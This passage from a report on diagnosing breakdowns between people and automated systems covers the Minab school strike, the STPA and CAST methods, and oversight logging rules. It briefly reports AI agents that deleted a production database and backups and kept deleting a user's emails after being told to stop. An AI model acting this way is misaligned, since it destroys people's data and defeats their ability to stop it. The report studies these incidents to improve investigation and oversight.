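The second row is fairly well established. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) described the preliminary finding within two weeks of the strike, and the UN mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. President Trump said in March that he believed Iran was responsible for the strike, and the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. The mission's finding addresses whether the US did enough to verify the target, but it doesn't settle which step in the process failed.

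Nearly all accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

The accounts disagree about what happened next, and the two fullest point to nearly opposite failures. In Bloomberg's version, Maven recommended the site as a first-day target, and some users took the lack of any warning as a sign that the record was sound. That would be an omission error, like those Skitka's students made in a flight simulator. In CNN's version, the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about old intelligence, and people bypassed them for "expediency". That would be under-reliance, at least on the alerts. Both versions could be true if the alerts were in different software, or if some people ignored them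 while others never saw them. In either case, the visible result is that an old record went through unchecked.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If that describes the contract accurately, it fits Bloomberg's version fairly well. The software did what its supplier had agreed to, some users thought it did more, and it isn't clear where they got that idea. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war largely performed as programmed, which would also be true of the alarm aid in the invented plant.

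An early article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), gives a rival account, though less of one than its headline suggests. It cited former military officials and others, who blamed the people who compile target lists over many years for missing the changes in the images. That explains how the error got into the database, but not why it was still there on February 28. The article appeared in March, months before the reports about Maven's users. Its sources said a further human review normally takes place in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but they didn't know what had happened in this case.

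The error may have been possible without AI. In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, partly because its databases still had the embassy at an old address, and no AI chose that target. Maven clearly changed the pace, cutting work on target lists from hours to minutes. Meanwhile, according to Bloomberg's sources, Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the Minab site. One person spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would need about 167 hours, or roughly a month of ordinary working weeks. A larger team might have caught the error with or without Maven, and it might also have been caught in a slower campaign.

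Palantir has reportedly since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already caught some. This is close to the right fix if Maven's users took the lack of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong. But if they were dismissing alerts because they had no time to deal with them, the function adds more alerts that they have no time for.

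## What methods and records could locate the breakdown?

The two fullest accounts of the Minab strike differ on whether people dismissed an alert or never got one. If anyone recorded what appeared on each user's screen, that record could settle this. Engineers have to decide what to record before an accident, so they need a way to identify where people and machines could misinform each other.

### Mapping the control loops in advance

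Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of broken parts. One of her reasons is that investigators' ideas about how accidents happen influence both the data they collect and the causes they name (Leveson, 2004). At the invented plant, an investigator looking for a chain of failures would find a leak and an operator who missed it, and might never ask what the aid's score measured.

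Her method for use before an accident is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps. At the plant, they would go like this:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or a ruined reactor, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system, such as "the cooling pressure is below 6 bar while the reactor is hot". "The operator is distracted" doesn't qualify, because it is only one possible cause, and naming it this early makes the others easier to overlook.
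2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what can send commands to what, and what feedback comes back. Every controller in the drawing, human or machine, has beliefs about the process. The drawing doesn't assume that anyone obeys a command or that feedback arrives.
3. They go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe. Suppose the operator can close a valve to isolate a leak. It would be dangerous to leave the valve open during a leak, to close it when nothing is wrong, to close it too late or to reopen it too soon.
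4. They write scenarios that explain why each of these might happen, including cases in which the operator sends the right command but the valve doesn't respond.

Coordination problems can show up as early as the second step, because the analysts derive the feedback from people's responsibilities. In the handbook's example, an airliner's crew must switch off the automatic brake controller if it malfunctions, so they need feedback about its faults. The plant operator has comparable responsibilities.

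| Responsibility | What the operator has to know | Feedback that would show it | Is it on the main screen? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the reactor cooled | The pressure is falling | The pressure trend | No |
| Step in when the controller can't keep up | The pump is working unusually hard | The pump's speed | No |
| Check the aid's ranking | A low rank means a slow change | A label explaining the score | No |

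An analyst could fill in the last column before the plant opened.

Many of the scenarios in the fourth step involve a controller, human or machine, that acts sensibly on a false belief. Thomas (2024) describes a spacecraft whose computer disabled its thruster in mid-air because vibration in the deploying legs had produced a false touchdown signal. Thomas (2020) applies the same analysis to an airliner that hit a sea wall. The pilot raised the nose at low speed, believing that the thrust was increasing or soon would. As at Bangalore, one of the two flight directors was still on.

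STPA does not estimate probabilities, so the plant's owners can't use it to tell how often a scenario will happen. It can also miss causes that the analysts don't think of, although Leveson and Thomas write that the underlying accident model omits none. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for the last step, partly because new practitioners can get stuck there and partly so that reviewers can spot gaps. Gaps are harder to find with a learned aid, because the analysts can write down "the aid ranks a serious alarm too low" but may not know which alarms this applies to.

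### The same drawing after an accident

Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) applies these ideas to past accidents. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) describes the method. Investigators start with the chain of events, then identify the hazard and draw the control structure that should have prevented it. They examine the physical process and work upward through the higher levels of control, which can include managers and regulators. They also study how the controllers coordinated and how the system drifted towards danger, then write recommendations based on their findings.

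Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list what a CAST analysis should establish about each part of the system: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the circumstances that explain them, and the flaws in its mental model. One of their examples is Comair flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The runway was too short, and 49 of the 50 people aboard died. An investigator using CAST would look beyond the crew's mistake to find out why the wrong runway looked right to them. Construction had recently changed the taxi route, and their charts did not show the current layout.

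At the plant, an investigator using CAST would ask the same questions about the designers as about the operator. Each acted reasonably given their own reading of the score, and the drawing would show that nothing in the system could have revealed the mismatch to either of them. *Engineering a Safer World* treats coordination between controllers as a separate class of accident cause, so investigators don't have to classify a case like this as "human error" or "design error".

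CAST can organise evidence but can't fill gaps in it. If no record shows what the operator believed, explaining an accident by a "flawed mental model" is as circular as explaining it by "complacency". The method also tends to find flaws at every level without showing which mattered most. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us about accident causation* counts CAST among four widely used systems methods, and investigators who used another might divide up the same accident differently and reach a different answer.

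### Two decision cycles side by side

STPA starts from a loss and works towards the exchanges that could cause it. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, start from the exchanges themselves. ("Left shifting" means doing a job earlier in a project.)

The analysts first draw an activity diagram with one lane for the person and one for the machine. Each goes through a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds. An arrow from one lane to the other marks an exchange and ends at the receiver's "observe" step. For each exchange, the analysts then go through a list of general ways it could fail, make these specific to the system, and trace each one back to its causes and forward to its effects.

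For an exchange in which a machine informs a person, one question is whether the person uses the output as its designer intended. The others concern the machine:

- How often is its output acceptable, and do its errors follow a pattern?
- Does the same input always give the same output, and can a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
- How does it handle uncertain data, and does it report its own uncertainty?
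- Does it get worse gradually, or suddenly, near the limits of what it was designed for?

Larwood and colleagues invented an example in which an AI recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers and an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. The example was inspired by a December 2023 incident in which a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency. Larwood and colleagues examine the point at which the AI has decided on a sequence and the controller observes it. One possible failure at that point is that the controller can't understand the recommendation in time.

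Tracing this back, they find two possible causes. The data may be at the edge of the system's range, or the sequence may keep changing because the system is too sensitive to small changes in its input. Tracing it forward, they find that the controller may start to ignore the AI (under-reliance) or follow its recommendations without understanding them (over-reliance). These problems can require opposite remedies, and the diagram can't show which would occur.

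Larwood and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no fixed method for the tracing, because how to do it depends on the system. They don't report testing their approach on a real system or comparing it with STPA. The failures they work out in detail all involve information going from machine to person, so the approach would need more work to handle a case like the Waymo worker's "No".

At the plant, however, an analyst who asks their question about the designer's intention would find the misunderstanding about rank almost immediately. An analyst using STPA would find it too, but only if someone had included the meaning of the score among the things an operator has to know.

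### Six records on one clock

To find out where a breakdown actually occurred, investigators have to follow the information across each exchange. That takes six kinds of record.

| Record | At the plant | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state of the process | Pressure, pump speed, valve positions | Whether there was a real fault, and when it began |
| The machine's inputs, version and output | All forty alarms, the version of the aid, the full ranking | Whether the aid worked as its designers intended |
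| What the screen displayed | A recording of the screen | What the operator could have known |
| What the person looked at | Gaze data from a camera | Whether the information reached the operator's eyes |
| What the person understood | Speech, notes, answers to questions | What the operator took it to mean |
| What the person and machine did | Commands and valve movements | Whether the response was right, and whether it took effect |

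All six need the same clock. Suppose the pressure alarm is added to the list and the operator opens the list 20 seconds later. If the screen recorder's clock runs 30 seconds behind the alarm log's, the operator will appear to have opened the list 10 seconds before the alarm was added. Investigators would conclude that the operator looked too early, when the alarm was already on the list.

No instrument records understanding directly, and it is hard to reconstruct afterwards. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kalinin and colleagues, who tried to recover the reasons for scientists' decisions from microscope event logs and could not fully do so. A cockpit voice recorder often captures what airline pilots believe because they have to talk to each other, but a lone operator has no one to talk to. The software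 could prompt the operator for a reason when they dismiss a group of alarms, but the prompt would come when they are busiest.

Gaze cameras and microphones also record people at work all day, and an employer could use the recordings to discipline them. Operators would have good reason to resist being recorded unless the rules allowed only accident investigators to access the recordings.

Investigators also need records from ordinary days. If operators leave the list closed in 95% of bursts and an accident almost never follows, the closed list alone doesn't explain why this burst ended in one. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues note that people often keep systems safe, but there is little data on how they do it. They cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned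 in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction.

### Reconstructing what the operator knew

Process tracing uses these records to reconstruct how a person's understanding developed. Investigators line up what the controlled process was doing, what the screen displayed, and what the person looked at, said and did. Wherever the person's behaviour changes, they look for the information that came just before. If the operator switches from one motor to another at minute 12, for example, an alarm about the second motor at minute 11 probably explains the switch. To help limit hindsight bias, investigators leave out anything that became known only later.

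Investigators can also play the screen recording back to the operator, pause it at each decision and ask what the operator was thinking. The answers are useful but not reliable, because the operator knows how the incident ended and may misremember.

In a simulator, experimenters can pause the scenario and question operators before they know how it ends. Questions such as "What is the cooling pressure?", "What is the pump doing?" and "What will the pressure be in ten minutes?" test whether operators perceive the situation, understand it and can predict what will happen. Experimenters can then check the answers against the simulator's data. But a question about the pump may remind operators to check it, so their performance afterward is slightly suspect. The method also can't show what the operators in an actual accident knew, only what operators tend to know in similar situations.

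### Diagnosing the plant

In the earlier example, inattention, misplaced trust, a poor display, a wrong mental model and overload explained the computer log equally well. Suppose the investigators now get all six records, with times counted from the power dip. The pressure alarm went off at minute 10 and the reactor lost its cooling at minute 40.

The operator sent a command about every 15 seconds until minute 22, then none until minute 29. During those seven minutes, the operator looked at the main screen, including a small line of text that read "30 more alarms". At minute 24, the operator told a colleague on the phone, "Thirty left, all low priority." In a training test three months earlier, the operator had answered that the aid would rank a slow leak "near the top".

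| Explanation | Record that could rule it out | What the investigators find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overload | Commands with times | Seven free minutes, when reading the list takes five |
| Inattention | Gaze and speech | The operator was discussing the alarms at minute 24 |
| A poor display | Screen, gaze and speech | The operator knew how many alarms were hidden |
| A wrong mental model | An earlier test of how the aid ranks | The operator got it wrong |
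| Misplaced trust | A habit of checking the list on earlier shifts | The operator rarely opened it |

The first three explanations are now very unlikely, although something unrecorded could still have kept the operator busy. The last two remain plausible, and if they were equally likely at the start, each now has a probability of about 50%.

The training test can help separate the two explanations. Suppose 80% of operators who take rank to mean importance would put a slow leak near the top, but only 20% of those who know what the score measures and trust the aid too much would do so, through carelessness. The operator's answer is then four times as likely under the wrong mental model, which raises the probability of that model to 80%. That is a good reason to change the training or the score first, but it isn't proof. The two explanations also overlap, because an operator who thinks rank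 means importance must also trust the aid to judge importance well.

### Replay with one factor changed

Engineers can also partly test whether a fix would have prevented the accident by replaying the event with one factor changed. Once they have replayed the original alarms and confirmed the aid's ranking, they can make the aid score consequences instead of speed and see where the leak ranks. If the aid's output is partly random, they need to run both versions many times and compare the averages.

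Experimenters can't replay the operator in the same way, because the operator now knows about the leak. They need other operators who haven't heard about the accident, and have to run the simulation with the change for some and without it for others. They should also change factors in combination, or they will miss pairs of faults like the buried alarm and the swapped valve labels.

### Testing person and machine together

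Testing two factors together, each with two levels, requires four conditions. Suppose operators in a simulator face a slow leak during a burst of alarms. The aid ranks the pressure alarm either in the top ten or well below it, and the main screen either shows the pump's speed or doesn't. The experimenters randomly assign operators to the four conditions and count how many in each detect the leak in time.

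| | Pump speed shown | Pump speed hidden | Effect of hiding it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aid right | 95% | 90% | −5 points |
| Aid wrong | 85% | 30% | −55 points |

The interaction is the effect of hiding the speed when the ranking is wrong minus its effect when the ranking is correct: (30 − 85) − (90 − 95) = −50 percentage points. Hiding the speed alone lowers detection by 5 points, and a wrong ranking alone lowers it by 10. If these effects added up, 80% of operators would still detect the leak with both problems present. Only 30% do, so the combination accounts for the other 50 points.

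Testing the screen with a good aid would have shown a loss of 5 points, and testing the aid with a good screen would have shown a loss of 10. Engineers might have accepted both losses. The nurse experiment varied the quality of the AI's prediction but always left the patient's data visible, so it covers only one column of a table like this.

With 50 operators in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction would run from about −69 to −31 points. That is precise enough to show a real effect, but the study would need 200 operators, more than most plants have. Giving each operator several cases would reduce that number, but the operators would learn to expect leaks.

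The result also gives some evidence about accidents like this one. When the ranking is wrong and the pump speed is hidden, 70 operators in 100 miss the leak. Showing the speed lowers that to 15, so it would have prevented at least 55 of the 70 misses, or 79%. By the same reasoning, a correct ranking would have prevented at least 60, or 86%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because many of the misses needed both problems. The test can't show why operators missed the leak, or whether the operator in the accident would have caught it with a better screen. Only the records can show whether the pump's speed was really hidden that day.

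After the 737 MAX crashes, aviation authorities asked two standards committees to address how safety assessments treat pilots' reactions. According to Neogi and colleagues, aircraft makers analyse these reactions under their own internal processes, but there is still no well-established industry guide to checking assumptions about them. In *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) give the basic reason for testing an AI component together with the people, procedures and other systems around it, which is that its effect on safety depends on them. Their framework assesses a design repeatedly as it matures, but it excludes generative AI and systems that keep learning in use.

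### Following errors through an X-ray laboratory

Luthra and colleagues had a nearly complete record to work with. One scientist and a team of AI agents ran X-ray experiments on nanoparticles in three sessions totalling more than 50 active hours. One agent led the team, while others ran the instrument, analysed data, chose where to measure next and produced charts. They communicated in text, and the researchers kept all of it. An AI auditor then reviewed the transcripts and, where it could, identified who had introduced, caught and fixed each error.

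More than one participant was involved in 59% to 68% of corrections, depending on the session. The same participant introduced, caught and fixed the error in only 7% to 13%. The scientist caught many errors but made only one fix in all three sessions.

Any diagnosis would benefit from comparing what a machine was told to do with what it did. In one case, a scientist asked for a minimum step of 0.01 mm between measurements, and the lead agent checked the setting and confirmed it. The scientist then noticed on a chart that the measured points were still 0.05 mm apart, and another agent found and corrected the fault in the code. An investigator with only the settings file would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

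The audit's overall results seem fairly reliable. Two AI models from another company confirmed 79% to 94% of its reconstructed chains of events, and a human checker confirmed 62% to 86%. The share of corrections that involved several participants barely changed when the researchers counted only the chains that both models had confirmed. Individual chains are less certain, and an accident investigation usually depends on a single chain.

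The study covers one scientist at one facility. It counts corrections, so it omits errors that nobody caught, which are the ones that cause accidents. The scientist's instructions were also already in writing, whereas a control-room operator's glance at a gauge leaves no written record.

### Sorting failures by what the user could do

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) began with 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents and kept 695 in which an AI agent had failed in its dealings with people. They define "agent" broadly enough to include chatbots. They sorted the failures into 12 types in three groups: those that arise while the agent is working, those that arise once something has gone wrong, and those that build up over time.

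Some of the distinctions Wang and colleagues draw would help an investigator. They use "no timely intervention" for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. They use "intervention or handoff failure" for one in which an agent began deleting a user's emails and carried on after she repeatedly told it to stop. The first problem calls for a delay or an approval step, and the second for a stop command that works. Each classification was based on evidence in the reports rather than guesses about anyone's state of mind, and two people classifying incidents separately mostly agreed.

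The types describe what the user couldn't see, stop or undo, but not why. They would be little help in explaining the case of the plant operator, who could have opened the list at any time. The incidents come from public reports, mainly about software, so the counts don't show how common each failure is. For example, 54 of the 60 cases of "no timely intervention" involved agents working with little human involvement. That makes sense, but the count may also be high because such agents are newer and attract more press.

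Wang and colleagues found that neither database records how independently the agent was working, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. Adding these fields would take little work and would probably help future diagnosis more than another set of categories. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) offers one such set, which groups risks from published research into six clusters, such as "trust miscalibration" and "capability erosion". The clusters summarize the literature reasonably well, but investigators would find it hard to check labels like these against a log.

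### Simulated crews and famous accidents

Two hundred operators are hard to find, so it would be useful if AI could stand in for them. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to play three members of the control-room crew at Three Mile Island in 1979 and at Chernobyl in 1986. Each agent got a description of its character's knowledge, rank and habits under stress. In every round, a program reported what the real plant had done by that point, and the agents discussed it. The model then scored the transcript on measures such as how long the crew took to reach the right diagnosis and how much it suppressed dissent.

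A run passed if it matched the historical record on every measure that applied. Ten of 23 usable runs passed for Three Mile Island, and ten of 19 for Chernobyl. In the Three Mile Island runs that passed, the crew took an average of 134.8 minutes to reach the right diagnosis, compared with 138 in the actual accident.

The agents had help matching history. In every run, a hidden moderator checked after each round whether they were departing from the real events and, if so, privately steered them back. In earlier trials without it, agents tended to find the right diagnosis much sooner than the real crew. In the Three Mile Island runs, the moderator suppressed overly rational thinking mostly in rounds 9 to 12, which ended about 120 minutes into the accident. In all 23 usable runs, the agents reached the diagnosis between minutes 130 and 140. The close match on timing may therefore mostly reflect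 when the moderator stopped intervening. The moderator also corrected junior agents who challenged their superiors, so the complete suppression of dissent in all 42 usable runs is unsurprising.

Xiao and colleagues defend the moderator as a substitute for the institutional and social pressures on real operators. A language model doesn't face those pressures, but a fair substitute would have to work without knowing how the accident unfolded. They attribute every failed run to unreliable scoring of one measure, the share of incorrect procedures, and conclude that the simulation is better than its pass rate indicates. This conclusion doesn't follow if the moderator produced the results on the other measures.

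Famous accidents would be a poor test even without a moderator. The model's training data almost certainly included accounts of both accidents, and the agents had the real operators' names, so a match could come from memorization. Both crews also failed, so a simulator that always predicted failure would score well. A fairer test would use unpublished recordings of real crews in training simulators, including crews that succeeded, and researchers would commit to their predictions in advance. Until then, simulated crews may be useful for suggesting scenarios for STPA, but not for estimating how real operators would behave.

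### What companies have to record

In 2017, the NTSB asked the U.S. Department of Transportation to define the data that investigators need from partly automated cars. It also asked NHTSA to have new cars record that data and to set a standard format for reporting it. In letters of April 14, 2026, after its BlueCruise investigation, the NTSB closed these requests as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded" and made two new ones. It asked NHTSA to require new cars with partial automation to notify the manufacturer automatically of serious crashes that the manufacturer must report, and to record at least whether each system was available, whether it was engaged or had refused to engage, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults.

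The minimum list would cover much of what the machine did and a little of what it displayed, but not what the sensors detected or where the driver was looking. Gaze data were central to the San Antonio findings. Carmakers will have to comply only if NHTSA turns the recommendations into rules.

The European Union's legal requirements go further. Article 12 of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system is working. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, staying aware of automation bias, and overriding or stopping them. However, for most systems the Act doesn't list what a log must contain, so a plant could log every ranking its aid produced without recording what the operator saw.

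These duties do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. The list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity.

The Act applies less directly to aircraft, cars, ships and trains. Stroeve and colleagues explain that it amended the existing laws for these industries so that its high-risk requirements must "be taken into account". Regulators in each industry still have to turn that into specific rules, so neither date by itself will oblige an aircraft or car maker to keep a log.
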